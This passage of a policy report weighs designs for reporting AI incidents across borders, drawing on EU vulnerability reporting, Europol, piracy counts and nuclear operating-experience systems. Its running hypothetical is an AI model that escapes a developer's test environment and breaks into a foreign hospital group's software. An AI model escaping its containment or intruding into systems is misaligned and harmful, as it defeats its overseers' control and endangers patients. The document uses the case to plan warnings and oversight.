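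Sending reports to both ENISA and the national teams was a compromise. Under the European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), manufacturers would have reported to ENISA, which would then have told the national teams. The Record's *EU governments reject requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to central cyber agency* describes how governments reversed this order in 2023. One worry was that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hostile states and criminals, and ENISA had only a little over 100 employees. The European Parliament still wanted ENISA to receive the reports, according to Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act co-legislators seek balance between roles of ENISA and CSIRTs*.

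The EU's arrangement is probably the best available evidence of what governments will accept. EU members share a market and a court, yet they refused to let companies report only to the central agency, though they did let it receive its own copy. Governments with less in common would be harder to persuade.

National teams also kept the power to delay notifying other countries for as long as is "strictly necessary" on cybersecurity grounds, but a team that does so must immediately give ENISA its reasons and say when it will release the information. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) describes acceptable grounds, such as a patch the manufacturer expects to release shortly or details so revealing that even an unskilled attacker could use them. If hackers have got into another country's response team, the delay can apply to that team alone. A team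 may delay only if the risk of sharing outweighs the benefit and limits on who may handle the information would not contain that risk.

The list of permitted reasons for delay doesn't include embarrassment, but a national team could still cite a permitted reason when its real motive was different. The Record notes that some national teams, such as Italy's, belong to their country's intelligence services. Such a service might want to exploit the flaw. ENISA would at least know about the delay and could question it.

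Another exception limits what ENISA sees. In the 72-hour notice about an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer can state that attackers have used the flaw in only one EU country, that sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing them would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a notice exists, the general type of product and exploit, and that the manufacturer has raised security grounds. ENISA can recommend, but not order, that the national team release the rest.

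The manufacturer has to claim this exception, so a government that wants to keep the details from ENISA must persuade the company to claim it. That may not be difficult if the government is a large customer. But the exception doesn't cover early warnings or reports of severe incidents, and ENISA would know whom to ask even from a notice with most of the details missing. If A withheld the details of the break-in at the hospital group in C under a rule like this, the alerting body would still know that A had a report about a model breaking into hospital software.

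ENISA has little power to bypass a national team and warn other countries itself. It may send information to EU-CyCLONe, a network of national authorities that handles cyber crises, if the information matters for managing a large-scale incident. A break-in at one hospital group probably wouldn't qualify.

The Act itself would do little about that break-in even if all three states were in the EU, because it covers products on the market and the developer in A was still testing its model. The maker of the hospital group's software might have to report the flaw once it found out, but it could dispute whether a model that escaped from a test is a "malicious actor".

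Some of the Act's practical rules would suit an AI alerting body. A company's representative can file up to 20 notifications before the national team has verified the representative's link to the company, so verification doesn't delay a first alert. Merely notifying doesn't increase the company's liability. But a manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. If the platform is offline, the manufacturer has to wait to file, although it can contact its national team directly in the meantime. A worldwide body would therefore need a telephone number as well as a website.

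It is too early to tell how often national teams delay sharing, or how quickly they share when they don't. The platform was only five weeks old when ENISA issued its guidance in mid-October, and the guidance included no count of notifications. So far the platform accepts only mandatory reports from manufacturers, but ENISA plans to open it later to voluntary reports from anyone.

### Permission given in advance

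Europol, the EU's police agency, used to depend on governments for information from companies. A company with personal data about a crime had to send it through a national unit, which links a country's police to Europol, or through an official contact outside the EU. According to the European Commission's evaluation, Europol could use the data only to work out which country or organisation should take the case.

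A 2022 reform let companies send data directly to Europol. According to the law's preamble on EUR-Lex, online companies may hold data that concerns several countries or is hard to link to any one country, and they had no single place to send it. Europol can now analyse the data, identify the countries concerned and forward it to their national units.

Governments gave this permission once, in a law, and don't approve each message, but they did set limits. Europol must erase the data within four months of last passing it on, unless an authority that received it sends it back as its own. Europol can tell a company that the data it sent is not enough to identify the right country. If Europol needs data from another company, it can ask a member state to obtain that data, and the state decides under its own law.

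An AI alerting body could help by working out whom to tell about an incident. The developer in country A may know only the network addresses that its model contacted. The body could find out that they belong to a hospital group in country C and call C's authorities.

Companies have used the new channel, though not heavily. Europol recorded 26 cases of cooperation with private parties under the main provision in 2023 and 285 in 2024, excluding reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Those reports rose from 169 to 508. Europol also received 605,316 tips about child sexual exploitation in 2024, but these are weak evidence of companies' willingness to write to Europol, because its system for them collects reports that companies have sent to an American clearing house.

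The results of the direct channel are less clear. Only five member states said they had any experience with the new rules, and none supplied statistics on results. The evaluation does list successful investigations. In one, Microsoft identified more than 394,000 computers infected with the Lumma malware in two months of 2025 and worked with Europol to disrupt it. But Microsoft was reporting other people's crimes, which is much easier than for an AI firm to report incidents caused by its own model.

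For AI, each home state could tell the alerting body which kinds of alert its developers may send without asking the state's permission. This would work like the ITU's rule that a government may let its companies apply directly. A state could exclude incidents on classified military systems, which would answer part of the sovereignty objection, and require developers to send it a copy of all other alerts.

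The terms for withdrawing permission matter as much as the permission itself. If A can withdraw it immediately, it can do so an hour after learning about the break-in. A notice period of several months would prevent this. The body should also publish a list of the states that have given permission, so that C knows before an incident which countries' developers can't warn it directly.

Europol's reform had an advantage that a worldwide system would lack, because EU governments pass laws of this kind by majority vote and can bind a government that objects. Country A can refuse to sign a treaty. Country B could still let its cloud providers report directly, even if A didn't let its developers do so.

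### A short hold

Under a short hold, the home government receives the developer's alert and has a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, to object. If it does nothing, the alert goes to the international body. Silence also counts as consent under the ITU's no-objection rule, but the period for objecting lasts months.

The hold gives A time to correct a false alarm, remove a military secret or add information from its intelligence services. It also means that the alert goes out unless someone in A decides to stop it and signs the objection, whereas on the home-government route a single ministry can stop an alert by never answering.

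If A's agency has the only copy of the alert during those 24 hours, the alert moves on only when an official sends it, regardless of the rules on silence. The developer could instead leave an encrypted copy with the alerting body, which would open it at the deadline. An unencrypted label could give the developer's name and the general kind of incident, much like the reduced notice that ENISA sometimes gets.

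The grounds for objecting should be narrow. "National security" could cover almost any break-in, while the EU's cybersecurity grounds at least require officials to explain how sharing the information would make things worse. But the EU rule sets no fixed limit on the delay, and "strictly necessary" can be interpreted about as loosely as "forthwith" in the nuclear convention. An AI rule could allow one objection lasting no more than 48 hours.

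Releasing part of a report can reduce the harm caused by the objection. The Commission's regulation lets a national team share only parts of a notification if those parts are enough for other countries to protect themselves. A could likewise withhold the exact flaw for a day while letting the body tell C to disconnect a particular hospital system.

The right length for the waiting period is hard to choose. If the model is still copying files, 24 hours is far too long, and an hour might be the most that C could accept. A one-hour limit would require A to have officials available at all hours who can read an alert and know whom to contact. For a near miss that is already over, a week's delay would probably do little harm. The rules should also let A release an alert early if it has no objection, so that C doesn't have to wait out the whole period.

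### A direct route when the home state fails to act

Under the fallback, the developer reports to A and may write to the alerting body only if A does not pass the report on. A would probably object to this design the least, because it keeps the home-government route as the default.

Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content must notify the EU country concerned if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life. If it can't tell which country that is, it reports to the country where it has its EU registration, to Europol, or to both. This fallback doesn't cover cases where the company knows the right government but that government refuses to act.

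International human rights bodies are a closer comparison. They generally expect people to try their own country's courts first, but make an exception when those courts take unreasonably long. But lawyers can argue for years over what counts as unreasonable, and the developer in A needs an answer while the hospital's systems are still open.

A deadline would be much easier to apply than a test of reasonableness. The alerting body could send the developer a receipt as soon as A's notice arrived. If no receipt came within 48 hours, the developer could notify the body directly. The deadline would still apply if A wrote to the developer that it was "reviewing the matter", since otherwise a government could block direct reports with a form letter.

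The developer would also have to be willing to use the fallback. A message to the alerting body is routine under simultaneous reporting, but under the fallback it implies that A's government has failed, and a company that depends on government contracts may prefer to give A another week. If the direct report were compulsory after 48 hours, the company could tell A's government that it had no choice.

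### Two counts of robberies at sea

Shipping has separate reporting systems for companies and governments, and they cover some of the same crimes. If robbers board a ship, its captain can report the attack to the International Maritime Bureau (IMB), which is part of a business organisation, the International Chamber of Commerce. The IMB warns other ships and publishes a worldwide count of incidents.

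ReCAAP is an agreement between governments to cooperate against piracy and robbery at sea in Asia. Captains report to national authorities, and each member's focal point sends the information to a centre in Singapore.

| Year | IMB, worldwide | ReCAAP, Asia | ReCAAP, Straits of Malacca and Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 116 | About 107 | 62 |
| 2025 | 137 | 132 | 108 |

The IMB's figures come from SWZ Maritime's *Piracy and armed robbery on the rise in 2025* (2026), and the figures for the straits come from The Star's *Seaborne robbery cases in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore highest* (2026). ReCAAP ISC's *132 incidents of piracy and armed robbery against ships in Asia* (2026) gives the regional total for 2025. The 2024 total is calculated from the 23% rise reported in The Maritime Executive's *Piracy surged in 2025 around Singapore but ReCAAP sees positive indicators*.

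The IMB almost certainly counted fewer incidents in Asia than ReCAAP did. If it had recorded all 132 of ReCAAP's incidents, only five of its 137 would be left for Africa, the Americas and the rest of the world. Its worldwide total also rose by only 21 in 2025, while ReCAAP's count for the straits alone rose by 46. Both agree that the waters around Singapore were the worst affected.

The most likely explanation is that captains don't bother to tell the IMB about minor thefts. In its annual figures, ReCAAP ISC put 67 of the 127 successful boardings and robberies in its least serious category. The robbers took nothing in about half of the incidents in the straits (India Seatrade News, 2026). A captain might radio the local authorities, who could catch the thieves, and see no reason to write to a business group as well. The two bodies may also classify or check incidents differently, which would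 explain some of the gap.

The government system recorded more incidents here, whereas someone worried about official secrecy would expect it to record fewer. But a robbery by strangers does little damage to the reputation of the captain or the nearest government. Several governments can also hear about the same robbery. Ships & Ports' *Singapore and Malacca Straits Record 108 Ship Robbery Incidents in 2025* notes that Indonesia isn't a member of ReCAAP, although its marine police pursue the gangs involved. ReCAAP still recorded more than a hundred incidents in the waters Indonesia shares with its neighbours. In the hospital case, by contrast, most of the evidence about the model is in A, and no neighbour can supply it.

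Governments can also make arrests, which the IMB can't. India Seatrade News reports that about 87% of the 2025 incidents in the straits took place between January and July, and that the number fell sharply after arrests in July and August. ReCAAP ISC (2026) counted only 35 incidents in all of Asia in the first half of 2026. The timing doesn't prove that the arrests caused the drop, but it does support making sure that a government with police is told about an incident early, regardless of who else is told.

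Running two systems also makes it easier to find gaps in reporting. Someone who matched the IMB's and ReCAAP's lists robbery by robbery could see which kinds of robbery each list misses, and could estimate how many appear on neither by using capture-recapture, a method epidemiologists use.

### What nuclear operators tell each other

Nuclear power also has one system for companies and another for governments. Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Nearly every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Members send each other reports on faults, accidents and near misses, and their engineers review one another's plants.

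Governments report events through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. A coordinator in each participating country, usually at the safety regulator, chooses events that other countries might learn from and reports them.

WANO's system can cover smaller events, because a plant doesn't have to convince its regulator that a sticking valve is of international interest. The governments' system is more selective, and a regulator can examine the event before anyone abroad reads about it. This division is sensible for lessons that can wait, but it would work poorly for urgent alerts, which neither system is meant to send. The 1986 convention covers those, and under it only governments have a duty to notify.

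Both systems keep their full reports from the public. WANO shares its reports only with its members, which don't include governments. The IAEA's system is open only to approved users in the participating countries, but the two agencies occasionally publish summaries. Outsiders therefore can't compare the two sets of reports as they can compare piracy counts.

Secrecy presumably makes nuclear operators more candid, since their accounts of mistakes are less likely to end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Operators also have a strong shared interest in one another's safety, because an accident at one plant can lead to the closure of others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed several reactors that had nothing wrong with them. AI developers would face a similar public reaction to a disaster at a rival, but they compete for the same customers all over the world, which most nuclear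 plants do not, so they may be more reluctant to describe their mistakes to one another.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would be the natural place for an AI version of WANO. It could help other developers learn how the model in A got out of its test environment. But neither the hospital group in C nor C's government would be a member, so the Forum could spread lessons from near misses and full reports without warning any of the people at risk.

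### The break-in under each design

The table below applies the four designs to the break-in, using the fast developer from the earlier delay calculation. The developer discovers the break-in after six hours and sends its report at hour 18. The alerting body receives and reads a message within an hour of its being sent, then warns C immediately. The illustrative figures show the hour at which C receives the warning if A agrees after two days, never answers, or objects as soon as it hears.

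| Design | A agrees after two days | A never answers | A objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-government route alone | 67 | Never | Never |
| Direct route alone | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Simultaneous report | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Advance permission, already given | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Short hold of 24 hours | 43 | 43 | Never, or 67 if an objection lasts only 48 hours |
| Fallback after 48 hours | 67 | 67 | Never, or 67 if an objection doesn't count as acting |

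All four designs protect C from a government that is only slow or disorganised, though the fallback saves no time if A eventually agrees. The designs differ much more when A wants to keep the incident quiet.

With a simultaneous report, A's objection comes too late to stop the alerting body from learning that a model broke into a hospital. A can still dispute the facts, punish the developer or ask the body to keep the details confidential. If the rules included the EU's exceptions, A might delay the technical details, but the body would know they were still to come.

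Advance permission gives the same result if A has granted it and can't withdraw it overnight. If A never granted it, the developer can report only through its home government, and C hears at hour 67 or not at all. A government that expects to want to keep an incident secret one day will refuse permission at the start, but it would have to refuse publicly, and other countries could ask why.

Under the short hold, A can stop the alert by objecting, but if the alerting body has a sealed copy, it would still know that a developer in A had reported an intrusion and that A had objected. It could press A for reasons and, if the rules allowed, tell other states to check their systems. Under the fallback, if A's objection counts as acting, there is no record outside A of the report or the objection. C is therefore much worse off under the fallback, even though both entries in the table are "never".

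The table also assumes that nobody in A interferes before hour 18. But the developer might phone a contact in its government as soon as it found the break-in, and the contact might ask it to wait. None of the designs prevents that call. A legal duty to report would give the developer a good reason to refuse to wait, but A would first have to accept that duty by passing a law or joining a treaty. A could also cite official secrecy to forbid the developer from sending anything abroad, and a developer that obeyed would send nothing under any of the four designs.

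For the slow developer, which took 84 days to send its report, the designs still differ by at most two days unless A blocks the report.

A and C would probably rank the designs in opposite orders. A would prefer the fallback, because A would hear first and have the most chances to keep control, while C would want the alerting body to have its own copy from the start. The EU's governments had the same disagreement over the Cyber Resilience Act and settled on simultaneous reports with a limited power to delay them. But each of those governments could expect to receive warnings fairly often, whereas a country that is home to several frontier developers may expect mostly to give them.

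A's objection also wouldn't bind B. If B had given its cloud providers advance permission, one of them could tell the alerting body that a customer's machines had opened unexplained connections to addresses in C. The provider might not notice the connections for days and couldn't say that a model was responsible, but C could start looking for an intruder while A was still objecting.
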